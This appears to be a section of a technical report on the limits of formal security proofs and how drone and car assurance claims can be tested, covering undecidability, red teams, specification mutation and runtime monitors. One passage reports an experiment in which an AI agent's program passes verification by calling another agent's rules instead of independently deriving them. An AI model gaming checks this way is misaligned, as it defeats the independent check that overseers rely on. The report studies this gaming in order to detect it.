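Several failures in the earlier sections came from assumptions that nobody had written down, such as the assumption that a processor has no hidden state like ARM's exclusive monitor. Critics who doubt that a careful team at a drone company could eventually list every such assumption often conflate two problems. The first is that no general method can answer some questions about a model, even when the model is fully described. The second is whether the model includes everything in the world that matters, which would remain a problem even if every question about models were easy to answer.

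### Access rights

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a computer can work out who might eventually gain access to a file. Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A system also has a fixed list of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, this command lets an owner share a file:

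if own in (owner, file) then enter read into (friend, file)

Suppose a drone's owner wants to let a repair contractor read the flight log, and needs to know whether the contractor could pass that right on. Harrison and colleagues call a starting table safe for a right r if no sequence of commands ever puts r into a cell that did not already contain it. They proved that no algorithm can decide this for every system and every starting table.

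The proof builds a Turing machine inside the table. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that can run any algorithm. It has a list of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The construction works as follows:

1. Each tape cell that the head has visited becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The subject at the head's position also has a right that stands for the machine's current state.
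3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. If the rule is "in state q, on reading X, write Y, move right and enter state p", the command checks for q and X, deletes them, gives the same subject Y and gives the next subject p.
4. When the head moves past the last visited cell, the command creates a new subject.

At most one command can apply at any moment, so the table copies the machine step by step. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decides safety could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can do that for every Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide safety.

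The theorem rules out a single method for all systems, but any particular system may still be easy to analyse. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who can work on restricted or individual cases. If no command creates anything, the table cannot grow, so a program can in principle check every arrangement of it, although this may take impractically long. Safety is also decidable if each command makes only one change, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later found a mistake in the original proof of how hard it is to decide safety in that case, and traced it to a faulty assumption (*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*).

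Safety can also be decided efficiently for some more realistic systems. In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system whose safety a program can decide in time proportional to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara (2005) rejected as a "myth" the claim that safety is undecidable wherever owners control access to their own files. Their algorithm for a well-known scheme of this kind takes time that grows with the cube of the input size, so doubling the input takes about eight times as long. The seL4 theorem on authority confinement likewise answers a question about how rights spread in one particular kernel.

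Li and Tripunitara also discuss a modelling error in the 1976 paper that earlier work had pointed out. An owner can always give a right away, so Harrison and colleagues deleted trusted people from the table before the analysis to avoid trivial answers. But an untrusted user may use a trusted one as an intermediary, and deleting the trusted user hides that route. An algorithm would then give the correct answer for a table that omits a relevant user.

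*Guarantees in Software Security* (Böhme, 2024) cites Rice's theorem, which has the same limited scope. The theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given non-trivial property. A verification tool can still give a sound guarantee about every program it accepts if it is allowed to reject some harmless ones.

### A 2026 theorem about complexity

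*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a limit specific to AI. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a list of a million coin toss results almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it.

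Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output satisfies the policy. Let T be a formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. The theorem is that, for every sufficiently large n, T cannot prove any statement of the form:

P(x) ∧ K(x) > n

Suppose T did prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could list T's proofs until it found this one, and then output x. The program would need only the rules of T, the number n and instructions for searching, which might take 10,000 bits. So a program of 10,000 bits would output x, even though T proved that no program of a million bits or fewer can. That contradicts the condition that T proves only true statements.

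The theorem is correct, but it does not support Hasan's main conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all the policy-compliant cases above any given level of complexity. The theorem is about proving P(x) and K(x) > n together, whereas a verifier needs to prove only P(x). Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that K(x) > n is unprovable by itself, and the policy plays no role in the argument.

Suppose the car in the braking example has a policy of braking whenever the measured distance is 44.3 m or less, and each x contains a camera image, a distance reading and the car's command. Random noise in the image gives x a very high complexity, but the verifier can still certify the case by checking only the reading and the command. More generally, if a computer can calculate whether any given case satisfies a policy, an ordinary formal system can prove that each satisfying case does so, however complex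 the case is.

No such calculation exists for some policies, such as one requiring that an arbitrary program never reveal a key, however long it runs. No formal system can prove every true case of such a policy. This limit comes from undecidability, which researchers knew about long before AI verification.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. That may be good engineering, but it does not remove the limit he describes, because T can already certify any case that has a proof in T. His theorem is no reason for an assessor to doubt a verified drone.

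### Smith on models and the world

In 1960 an American early-warning system mistook the rising moon for a massive missile attack (Ladkin, 1996, *Limiting Program Verification*). In *The Limits of Correctness*, written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) asked whether a proof that the system was correct would have prevented the mistake. He also asked whether such proofs could rule out a catastrophe if computers were to launch missiles within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene. In an extract published by the University at Buffalo, he answered no, because a program "proven correct" may still not do what its makers intend.

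Smith argued that a program and its specification both depend on a model of the world, but a correctness proof compares only the program with the specification. If the designers' model of the sky contained only missiles, aircraft and satellites, a program could meet its specification and still report the moon as an attack. Checking the proof again would not help, because the moon appears nowhere in it. The designers could add the moon, but the model would still leave other things out, because every model simplifies the world.

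Smith's philosophical argument does not prove that every model omits something important. The proof by Khakpour and colleagues, for example, was still usable even though its model misdescribed how real ARM chips treat unknown values. Smith's argument gives an assessor a reason to investigate the model separately from the proof, but no estimate of how likely the model is to fail.

### Herley on claims that nobody can refute

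Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, turned a similar concern into a series of short proofs. A break-in disproves the claim that a system will never suffer a bad outcome, but no observation can prove that claim, because a break-in could still happen later.

Suppose someone claims that measure X is necessary for security. To refute the claim, a critic would have to produce a secure system without X. But nobody can observe that a system is secure, so no observation can refute the claim. This proof is valid, but it assumes that "secure" refers to an unlimited future. By contrast, a claim that nobody will break into a drone this year can be shown true or false by the end of the year.

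A single break-in at a system with X, however, refutes the claim that X is sufficient for security. Security guarantees are claims of this kind, where X is the proven property together with the assumptions.

The assumptions inside a proof differ in the same way. If designers wrongly assume that attackers cannot forge a signature, a forgery will expose the mistake. But if they wrongly assume that attackers can read the drone's memory, nothing will reveal that defending against this was unnecessary. Designers therefore keep adding defences as new attacks appear, and no observation gives them grounds to remove one. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the claim that a secure password must be longer.

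Unnecessary defences use up a drone's limited power and processing time. Herley adds that people who mistake several sufficient measures for necessary ones may find that no design can include them all. For example, halting the computer at any sign of tampering, as Intel's SGX did, may be enough to protect its secrets, and never halting it may be enough to keep the drone in the air, but no computer can do both.

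The security writer Bruce Schneier responded that Herley's argument was "both true and not true". In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, he agreed with most of it, especially for cryptography, where people can either show that an algorithm is insecure or point to how much effort experts have spent on it. That effort is evidence, though it cannot establish that an algorithm is secure.

### "Secure" as a universal claim

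Böhme argues that calling a system secure is a universal claim, which no amount of evidence can confirm. This is the problem of induction applied to attacks. He adds that people may not even know which properties a system needs. For example, on Google's Pixel phones, an attacker could recover the original screenshot from a cropped version that the owner had shared. It is obvious in hindsight that cropping should destroy the hidden part, but a proof about the phone's software would have covered this requirement only if somebody had thought to state it.

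Even the right property is not enough if its formal version is too narrow. Böhme describes Sancus and VRASED, two designs for protecting programs on small devices, both with security proofs. Bognar and colleagues identified nine assumptions behind them and showed how an attacker could exploit each one. One assumption was that all components use keys of the same size.

Checking an assumption also requires tools, and relying on those tools means making further assumptions. Böhme recalls Ken Thompson's demonstration that a compiler can secretly insert a weakness into the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself. The compiler's source code then looks clean, and recompiling it does not remove the weakness. Someone who suspects the compiler can check it with another tool, but then has to trust that tool, so the list of assumptions ends where people decide to stop checking.

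Some writers go further and claim that every system is insecure. Böhme (2025), in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, claims that an attacker can always exploit properties that nobody knew were needed. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern deployed software still contains undiscovered vulnerabilities. Herley's argument applies to these claims too, because fifty years without a break-in would not refute them. They are plausible for large programs with a long history of bugs, but much less convincing for a narrow property of a small verified component. The fact that nobody can confirm a system is secure also does not imply that an attack exists.

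### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes equipping an AI system with three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. This approach is more ambitious than containment verification, which can limit the types of action an agent takes but cannot establish what those actions will cause. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop it.

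In the same year, Andrew Dickson objected that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a verifier could deduce what will happen. He argued that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world.

The proposal already makes its guarantee relative to the world model, so Dickson's objection does not refute it. Its supporters can also answer that a model can allow a range of outcomes, or give probabilities, instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and that the proof can cover the whole range. The dispute is then a practical one, over whether a model broad enough to be true still lets the system do anything useful. In the lane example, a wide limit on position error left the car with no provably safe action.

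Whether the assumptions can be complete probably depends on the task. A model of a drone inside a fenced test area might need only the drone's position, speed and battery charge, and limits on the wind. A model of the effects of an office agent's emails would have to cover what the readers do next, so Dickson's objection is much stronger for the office agent.

### Proofs about a learned model

An October 2026 experiment in *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan et al.) shows on a small scale what happens when a proof depends on an incomplete world model. An AI agent learns the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. The agent writes its guesses about the rules as short programs and, before continuing, must revise any guess that contradicts a recorded move. It then translates the rules into Lean, a proof assistant, and proves what is possible in the learned model.

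In one game, a player moves a block to an exit within a fixed budget. Most moves use one unit, and collecting fuel restores ten. The researchers made two levels impossible by setting the budgets at 18 and 35. They knew from an exhaustive search of the game's program that winning required at least 19 and 36 units.

To prove that a level is impossible, the agent can look for a function V that gives each state w a lower limit on the remaining cost. If action a leads from w to w′, V must satisfy:

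V(w) ≤ cost(w, a) + V(w′)

V must also be zero or less when the player has won. Adding up the inequalities along any winning sequence shows that its total cost is at least V(w₀), where w₀ is the starting state. If V(w₀) exceeds the budget, no sequence can win within it, including sequences the agent never tried. But the agent checks the inequality only for moves in its model. If the real game allows another move, a win with a lower total cost may exist.

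The agent produced a valid proof in all six runs, three on each level. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which had coding tools but not the new method, produced none in twelve runs. However, only four of the agent's six proved minimum costs were correct for the real game. In one run, the agent had not learned that a block can collect fuel by growing onto it, so it proved a minimum of 20 instead of 19. In another, it attributed a failed shot to limited range when the terrain had blocked it, and it proved a minimum of 47 instead of 36.

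Both faulty models still led to the true conclusion that nobody could win within the original budget. With a budget of 19, the faulty proof for the first level would have led to the false conclusion that the game was unwinnable. Nothing in the proof distinguished the two cases, because the error was in the model's rules.

Pan and colleagues told the agent only that it could win using fewer units. The agent kept playing, found the faulty rule in both cases and proved the right minimum, apart from a harmless difference over whether the winning move uses a unit. Listing the rules that a proof uses also makes errors in the model easier to find. In a separate test, the researchers inserted one false rule into a model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move that the model predicted wrongly. Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 runs without the list and in 29 with it. Telling Claude exactly which rule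 was false raised this only to 30.

Such a proof can apply to the real game even if the model is incomplete. Pan and colleagues showed that the model only has to reproduce every optimal winning sequence, so it can be wrong about moves that do not affect those sequences. They searched the game's program and confirmed that five of the six proofs could be extended to the real game.

The real world has no program that a drone company could search in this way, and nobody can tell the company in advance that a cheaper attack exists. The games were also much simpler than a drone's surroundings, with separate moves, no randomness and immediate feedback. The experiment is good evidence that explicit rules make a wrong model easier to repair, but it does little to show that an agent could learn an adequate model of a city.

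### Claims an assessor can accept

An assessor should reject any claim that a system is secure under all conditions or that its list of assumptions is complete, because no evidence could establish either. The assessor should be equally sceptical of someone who dismisses a proof because "security is undecidable", and should ask which question is undecidable and for which class of systems. The proof may concern a single system for which somebody has already answered that question.

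Slides from Microsoft (2016), where Herley worked, recommend stating the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. Their example is lifeboats. Most ships never sink, so voyages with and without lifeboats have nearly the same outcomes overall, and the benefit appears only when comparing ships that do sink. Similarly, a drone company that gives each drone its own keys should claim that a thief who takes one drone cannot read the other drones' messages. An assessor can test that claim by handing a drone to a red team, but "our fleet is secure" is too vague to test.

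A time limit also helps. The company might claim that for the next twelve months no drone will execute a command from anyone without a valid key, provided the processor matches its model and the cryptography is not broken. If a drone executed even one forged command, the claim or one of its conditions must have been false. Confidentiality claims are harder to check this way, because someone who copies a drone's video may leave no trace. A year without a reported incident is therefore weaker evidence for these claims, and the assessor has to rely more on examining the assumptions directly.

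## Testing the assumptions before deployment

Nobody can show that a list of assumptions is complete, but an assessor can test the assumptions on it and search for missing ones. The work has four steps:

1. Write each assumption so that an observation could show it to be false.
2. Rank the assumptions by how much depends on them.
3. Try to break them, starting with the most important.
4. When one breaks, repair the model or the system and test again.

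### Writing and ranking the assumptions

Li and colleagues left statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" out of their survey because no observation could disprove them. A drone company could instead write that the wind never exceeds 12 m/s below 100 m, which a wind gauge reading could disprove. Li and colleagues also required each assumption to be one that some system could meet. Murray and van Oorschot suggest the term "dangling proof" for a proof whose assumptions no deployed system meets.

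For each assumption, Li and colleagues recorded which guarantees it supports and what the original paper said would happen if it failed. The drone company can rank its assumptions from a similar record:

| Assumption | Observation that would show it false | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the processor can write to the kernel's memory | A network card overwrites kernel data in a test | Every claim that relies on isolation, including the geo-fence and the secrecy of keys |
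| The GPS position is within 10 m of the true one | A tracking camera on the ground measures a larger error | The geo-fence |
| Nobody without the key can forge a command | The drone accepts a command from a tester who has no key | The claim that the drone obeys only authenticated commands |

The assumption about the kernel's memory comes first, because an attacker who overwrites the kernel can disable the geo-fence and read the keys. Fewer guarantees depend on the GPS assumption, but it is much more likely to fail where interference is common, and a test flight is cheap, so the company might test it early anyway.

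### Red teams and bounties

A red team attacks the actual system rather than a model of it, so it can expose assumptions that nobody wrote down. The team should have the code and documentation, as the HACMS red team did, so that it can spend its time attacking the system instead of working out how it is built.

When an attack fails in testing, a better one might still succeed. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of Suricata, a program that monitors networks for intruders. Someone reading the code carefully found a one-line error that years of fuzzing had missed and that an attacker could have used to shut the program down.

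Böhme also points out that people find flaws only if they have a reason to look. For several years, hackers broke the restrictions on each new iPhone within a few weeks because there was a large market for doing so. A company can give people a reason to look by paying a bounty for each reported flaw. Böhme argues that an unclaimed bounty then indicates how hard the system is to break.

A bounty is a useful test only if it competes with what attackers could earn elsewhere. Böhme cites a study in which brokers paid $2.5–3 million for a complete attack on an Android phone or iPhone. If a $10,000 bounty went unclaimed, the drone company would learn little about what an attacker with a buyer like that could do.

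The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked standards for rigorous red-teaming of AI systems second in cost-effectiveness. Such standards would help buyers compare red teams, although some of the agenda's writers work for a company that sells red-teaming.

### Specification mutation

A red team may take weeks to discover that a specification permits something harmful. Specification mutation, the first step in Ji's tool FAST, is a faster way to look for such gaps. A tool makes a small change to verified code, such as deleting a line or replacing < with ≤, and runs the proof again. If the proof still passes although the program now behaves differently, the specification permits both behaviours, and one of them may be wrong.

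Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, give the example of a program that should return every element that two lists, a and b, have in common. Its specification required only that, for every x:

x ∈ result ⇒ x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b

If someone deletes the lines that add elements to the result, the program always returns an empty list. The proof still passes because an empty list contains no wrong elements. A drone using this program to find the no-fly zones along its route would find none and fly through them. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔ (if and only if) in the specification prevents this by also requiring the list to include every correct element.

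Amaral and colleagues applied their tool to 794 programs written in Dafny, the language of the proofs about PocketFlow, and generated 118,458 changed versions. On average, a program's specification caught 82% of the changes. One person then spent eight hours examining 284 changed versions that had passed, all from 24 programs:

- 77 revealed weak specifications, five in total.
- 157 behaved exactly like the original program, so the proof was right to pass.
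- 50 remained unclear.

Across the programs, 11,035 changes survived in functions whose specifications constrained the result. At about 100 seconds per change, one person would need about 310 hours to examine them. Amaral and colleagues therefore expect developers to run the tool on each piece of code as they write it.

The reverse method is to make the specification stricter and check whether the unchanged code still satisfies it. If it does, the original specification may have been too weak. Amaral and colleagues report that IronSpec, a tool that works this way, found two faulty specifications in 14 functions.

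Mutating code can only reveal that the specification doesn't cover something the code does. seL4's code had no line that cleared the exclusive monitor, so deleting lines could not have exposed that leak. For the same reason, mutation cannot show that a sensor is less accurate than the designers assumed.

### Comparing the model with measurements

To test a model of hardware or physics, engineers use it to predict a result and then measure what happens. The braking example assumed that the car slows at 6 m/s², which predicts a braking distance of 33.3 m from 20 m/s. Suppose a test on a damp road gives 40 m. The real deceleration is then:

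20² ÷ (2 × 40) = 5 m/s²

The engineers can correct the model to allow 10 m for reacting and 40 m for braking. With the 1 m allowance for sensor error, the car must then react at 51 m instead of 44.3 m. They can instead change the system by limiting the car to 18.4 m/s (66 km/h), so that it still stops within the original 43.3 m on the damp road. They could also restrict the guarantee to dry roads, which requires no engineering work but leaves the car without a guarantee whenever it rains.

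Such tests cover only the conditions engineers create and the quantities they measure. Böhme describes a wider search by Christopher Domas, who built a tool to find every instruction an x86 processor carries out, whether or not the manual lists it. He found unknown instructions, serious hardware faults and flaws in software that runs virtual machines. An assessor should prefer this kind of search where feasible, because it can reveal behaviour missing from both the model and the manual.

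### Vulnerability-guided hardening

Böhme proposes building the last two steps of the procedure into verification itself, so that a proof is no longer the end of the work. The method, which he calls vulnerability-guided hardening, works as follows for verified software:

1. Prove that the system has the required properties under the stated assumptions.
2. Attack the real system.
3. If an attack succeeds, find out which property, assumption or part of the proof method failed to account for it, and correct that part until the proof fails for the unrepaired system.
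4. Repair the system, prove it again and return to step 2.

The failed proof in step 3 shows that the corrected model now represents the attack. For seL4's exclusive monitor, the team would add the monitor to the hardware model and check that the confidentiality proof fails for the old kernel. They would then change the kernel to clear the monitor, after which the proof should pass. If the proof passed before that change, the new model would still be missing the leak.

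Böhme also recommends correcting for the most general version of each attack. Adding only the exclusive monitor to the model would not help with the next forgotten piece of processor state, so Murray's group went on to search for others.

In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program verification was bound to fail because, unlike in mathematics, no community of readers would challenge the proofs. Böhme replies that attackers can challenge them instead. His argument is philosophical, and he has not measured whether systems hardened this way suffer fewer break-ins. The process also ends only when attackers stop finding flaws, which may depend more on their budget than on how secure the system is.

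A repair can also introduce new problems. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish changes that allow a proof to succeed from changes that stop real attacks, and warn that nobody knows how much the two overlap. For example, they note that seL4's partition scheduler, which its developers added to make a proof succeed, might introduce certain timing leaks. After each repair, the assessor should therefore rerun the proof and repeat the original attack on the real machine.

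### How much confidence the tests give

Suppose the drone company has tested 20 assumptions and considers each 99% likely to hold. If they are independent, the probability that all of them hold is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

They may not be independent, since one bad batch of processors could falsify several at once. But the chance that at least one is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances:

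20 × 0.01 = 0.20

If 20 assumptions each have a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is at least 80%, whether or not they are independent. With more assumptions, the chance can be much lower. *AI for software engineering* (2025) gives the example of a program with 1,000 modules, each 99.9% likely to be correct. If the modules are independent, the whole program has only about a 37% chance of being correct.

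A series of trials can put an upper bound on how often an assumption is violated. Suppose the company makes 3,000 test flights and the GPS error never exceeds its assumed limit. If the violation rate per flight is p and the flights are independent, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 1 in 1,000. A fleet that makes 10,000 flights a day could still have about ten violations a day without contradicting the tests.

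Past success also says less about a long future than people might expect. If the company starts with no opinion about the violation rate, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after 3,000 clean flights the chance that the next 3,000 are also clean is:

3,001 ÷ 6,001 ≈ 50%

If one flight fails, the company may want to repair the fault and start counting again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume the repair changed nothing. With 3,000 clean flights and one failure, the chance that the next 3,000 are clean drops to about 25%.

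None of these figures bounds how often an attacker can cause violations. The bound of 1 in 1,000 applies to flights under the same range of conditions as the tests. If nobody transmitted false GPS signals during the tests, the tests provide no evidence about flights on which somebody does, and an attacker with a transmitter can cause a violation on every flight.

The 82% has the same problem if each 99% means that an assumption holds in 99% of ordinary conditions, because an attacker will look for the other 1%. If the company instead means that it is 99% sure each assumption holds in all conditions, including those an attacker creates, the arithmetic would apply to attackers too, but ordinary trials could not justify the 99%.

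### The probability of perfection

Some software safety researchers have tried to estimate a probability of this second kind, which they call the probability of perfection. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) starts from the certification of aircraft software, in which reviewers check requirements and code at great length. A fault found at that stage would cast serious doubt on the whole development process, so the purpose of the checks must be to increase confidence that there are no faults.

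Let p be the probability that the software has no faults that could cause a serious failure, and q the probability that faulty software fails on any one flight. Software without such faults never fails in this way, so the probability of n flights without a failure is:

P(n) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose software has probability p = 0.95 of being free of faults that could make it fail, and software with such a fault fails on each flight with probability q = 0.001. The software then survives 1,000 flights with probability 97% and 100,000 flights with probability 95%. If it were certain to have a fault, it would survive 1,000 flights with probability 37% and almost certainly fail within 100,000. The probability of survival never falls below p, however many flights there are. This matters for airliners because tests before certification cover perhaps 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of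 one type may make hundreds of millions.

Rushby and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate p. One is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of standards would ever fail. The other is to count how many such systems have been in service without failing. They acknowledge weaknesses in both methods and report no results from either.

The formula has an advantage for security that the paper does not discuss. An attacker who knows of a fault can trigger it on the next flight, which makes q equal to 1 and reduces P(n) to p. P(n) cannot fall below p, because an attacker cannot trigger a fault that does not exist. But p must then include the chance that every assumption about attackers is true.

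Murray and van Oorschot doubt that anyone can estimate such a number. They point out that perfection includes having the right requirements, and that for security the model would always have to match the behaviour of potential attackers as well as the system. They consider such estimates "necessarily fraught" without a lot of data to check them against. They also quote Verendel's earlier survey, which found little evidence that numbers can correctly represent security.

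For security, the doubts about estimating p outweigh the case for it. Aviation has many comparable systems with long records of failures, but few systems have been verified for security. Attackers have also tried much harder to break some of these than others, so a system may have survived for years only because nobody had a reason to attack it.

Rough probabilities can still help the drone company decide what to test. The chance that all 20 assumptions hold cannot exceed the chance that the least likely one does. If the engineers are only 60% sure that nobody can reach the drone's debugging port, further work on an assumption they are already 99% sure of will barely raise the chance that all 20 hold. The 60% can be a rough estimate as long as it is clearly lower than the rest.

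### Whether AI moves the difficulty to the specification

The effort that proofs require has limited how often anyone could repeat this procedure. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the proof that seL4's code follows its specification runs to about 165,000 lines. When the team added one feature to the kernel, updating the proofs took about a person-year.

Donaldson, a researcher at Imperial College London, considers the AI models of late 2025 much better at writing proofs than earlier ones. With their help, he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof assistant he had never used before. He does not have to trust the AI, because Lean rejects incorrect proofs. This still depends on the proof checker working correctly, and his group has found commercial hardware-verification tools that accepted false claims.

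Other evidence is less favourable. *PROMISE* (April 2026) describes AI-assisted proof methods as still far from scaling to large verification projects, despite some success on parts of seL4 and a file system. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) reports that only 855 of 2,727 AI outputs (31%) passed checks by another verification tool. The models in that study, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, are older than those that impressed Donaldson, so the result probably understates what current models can do. However, Donaldson's account is one expert's experience with a proof much smaller than seL4's.

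Donaldson and his collaborators have begun a larger test, Keystone, under the Safeguarded AI programme. They plan to use AI to build verified software for running language models. The task has an unusually clear specification, because a model's next word fragment is a mathematical function of its settings and the preceding text. But a proof that the software computes this function would not rule out one customer learning about another's requests from the timing of replies. Ruling that out requires a separate specification and assumptions about the hardware.

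Donaldson warns that a proof checker cannot detect a mistaken specification, and that reviewing and testing specifications matters more when AI writes the proofs. The results from MutDafny support him. Four of the five weak specifications came from programs that language models had written for an earlier study, and all four had passed verification despite their mistakes. The sample is too small to show that AI writes worse specifications than people do.

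AI can also satisfy a specification in a way that defeats its purpose. In an experiment described in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one AI agent writes eligibility rules, and another is supposed to work out the same rules independently and write a program for them. If the program calls the first agent's rules instead, it passes verification without providing an independent check. The paper treats this as "verification gaming", and the researchers search for such calls and remove those cases from their main result.

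Some tools use AI to test specifications instead. *SpecRL* (2026) uses a language model to generate plausible wrong answers to a problem and measures what share of them the specification rejects. This can expose the same gaps as mutation, such as a specification that accepts an empty list. The method requires a program whose correct answers are already known, so it cannot detect a misunderstanding of the task that everyone shares.

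When proofs take less effort, specifications and assumptions about the world make up a larger share of the remaining work. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) includes assumptions about the environment in what it calls the "specification bottleneck", because engineers have to state them before a tool can use them. MutDafny and SpecRL test what a specification requires of a program's results, but neither looks for unstated assumptions about processors, sensors or attackers. The closest evidence on finding such assumptions is the game experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which Claude found a false rule more often when it had a list of the rules that the proof used. However, the researchers had planted the error in a written rule, where it is easier to find than an assumption that nobody has written down.

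AI may help most with repairing proofs. Donaldson sees growing evidence that language models are good at updating proofs after code changes. If AI cut the time for an update from a person-year to a few days, the drone company could correct its model and rerun its proofs after every successful attack, as Böhme recommends. It would still need people or AI systems that can find the attacks.

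## Watching the assumptions in operation and revising the guarantee

An assumption that holds in tests can still fail in use. A runtime monitor is a program that keeps checking during operation whether the machine's behaviour still fits the model. This tests part of the transfer rule's assumption A, so the software can react if A turns out to be false.

### How ModelPlex derives a check from a proof

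*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks whether a machine's latest movement is one that the verified model could have made. Monitoring only the safety property itself would give the alarm too late. For example, a monitor that only checks whether a car has hit anything cannot prevent a crash.

Their main example is a water tank. A controller measures the water level x and sets a flow f, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains. The tank can lose at most 1 litre per second and overflows above level m. The controller runs again within ε seconds. Engineers first prove that the model never overflows:

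φ → [α*]ψ

Here φ describes the safe starting states, α is one cycle of control and movement, the star means the cycle can repeat any number of times, and ψ is the safety property. The square brackets mean that ψ holds after every possible run.

ModelPlex then derives the monitor from the same model:

1. Write x for the values at the previous check and x⁺ for the values now, without filling in any numbers.
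2. State the conjecture that some run of the model leads from x to x⁺.
3. Let a theorem prover simplify the conjecture. The prover replaces the program steps and equations of motion with arithmetic until it can go no further.
4. Use the arithmetic conditions that remain unproved as the monitor. At each check, the computer fills in the measured values and tests the conditions.

For the tank, where t⁺ is the time since the controller last ran, the conditions are:

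- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x) ÷ ε, so the controller chose a permitted flow.
- x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, so the level changed as the flow predicts.
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, so the controller ran on time.
- x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0, so the level never fell below empty.

The theorem guarantees that if the machine starts in a state satisfying φ and every pair of successive states passes the monitor, then the current state satisfies ψ. This holds because each passing pair is a step the model allows, so the whole history is a run of the model, and the original proof covers every run. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to safety rules for self-driving cars, describes the new state as inheriting the safety proof.

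A monitor for an exact model would raise alarms far too often, because real sensors and valves are never exact. Engineers therefore include the expected errors in the model and prove the revised model safe before deriving the monitor. Mitsch and Platzer also use interval arithmetic, so rounding errors can make the monitor stricter but cannot make it accept a state it should reject.

### A sudden jump and a slow drift

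The car in the braking example travels at 20 m/s, so in 0.1 seconds it should come 2 m closer to the obstacle. Suppose the readings normally differ from this prediction by up to 0.1 m, and the engineers set the tolerance at 0.2 m. If d is the previous measured distance and d⁺ the new one, the monitor checks:

|d⁺ − (d − 2)| ≤ 0.2

If the last reading was 100 m, the next should be about 98 m. An attacker who suddenly adds 10 m produces a reading of 108 m, and the monitor raises an alarm.

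The attacker can avoid this by adding only 0.1 m per step. Every reading stays within the tolerance, but after 100 steps, or 10 seconds, the measured distance is 10 m too long. The car then brakes too late and hits the obstacle, as it did in the original example. The attacker has to start when the car is about 234 m from the obstacle, because the car travels 200 m in those 10 seconds.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, analyse this weakness. If a sensor can be wrong by Δ, a monitor that compares only successive readings can let the error grow by up to 2Δ with every step. Their remedy is to carry forward the range in which the true value can lie. Suppose an aircraft measures another's constant speed with an error of at most 0.1, in whatever unit the model uses:

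| Reading | True speed according to this reading | True speed according to all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 | none possible |

The monitor raises the alarm because no constant speed fits the whole history of readings. A monitor that compared only the last two would accept them, since they differ by only 0.17.

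The car can use its history in a similar way. Its designers assumed that the distance sensor is never wrong by more than 1 m, so over any period the measured change in distance can differ from the true change by at most 2 m. A drift of 0.1 m per step breaks this limit after 2.1 seconds. If the reading was 1 m too long when the attack began, it would by then be about 3 m too long. To stop in time despite an undetected error of 3 m, the car has to react at 46.3 m instead of 44.3 m.

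This calculation assumes that the car knows its exact speed. If its speed measurement can be wrong by 1%, the predicted distance becomes uncertain by another 0.02 m per step, which allows the attacker a slower drift. Gaining 10 m from that allowance alone would take 50 seconds. The car would travel a kilometre in that time, much farther than the range at which its lidar could detect the obstacle. A drone that relies on GPS is less protected because an attacker who stays within radio range can continue the drift for the whole flight.

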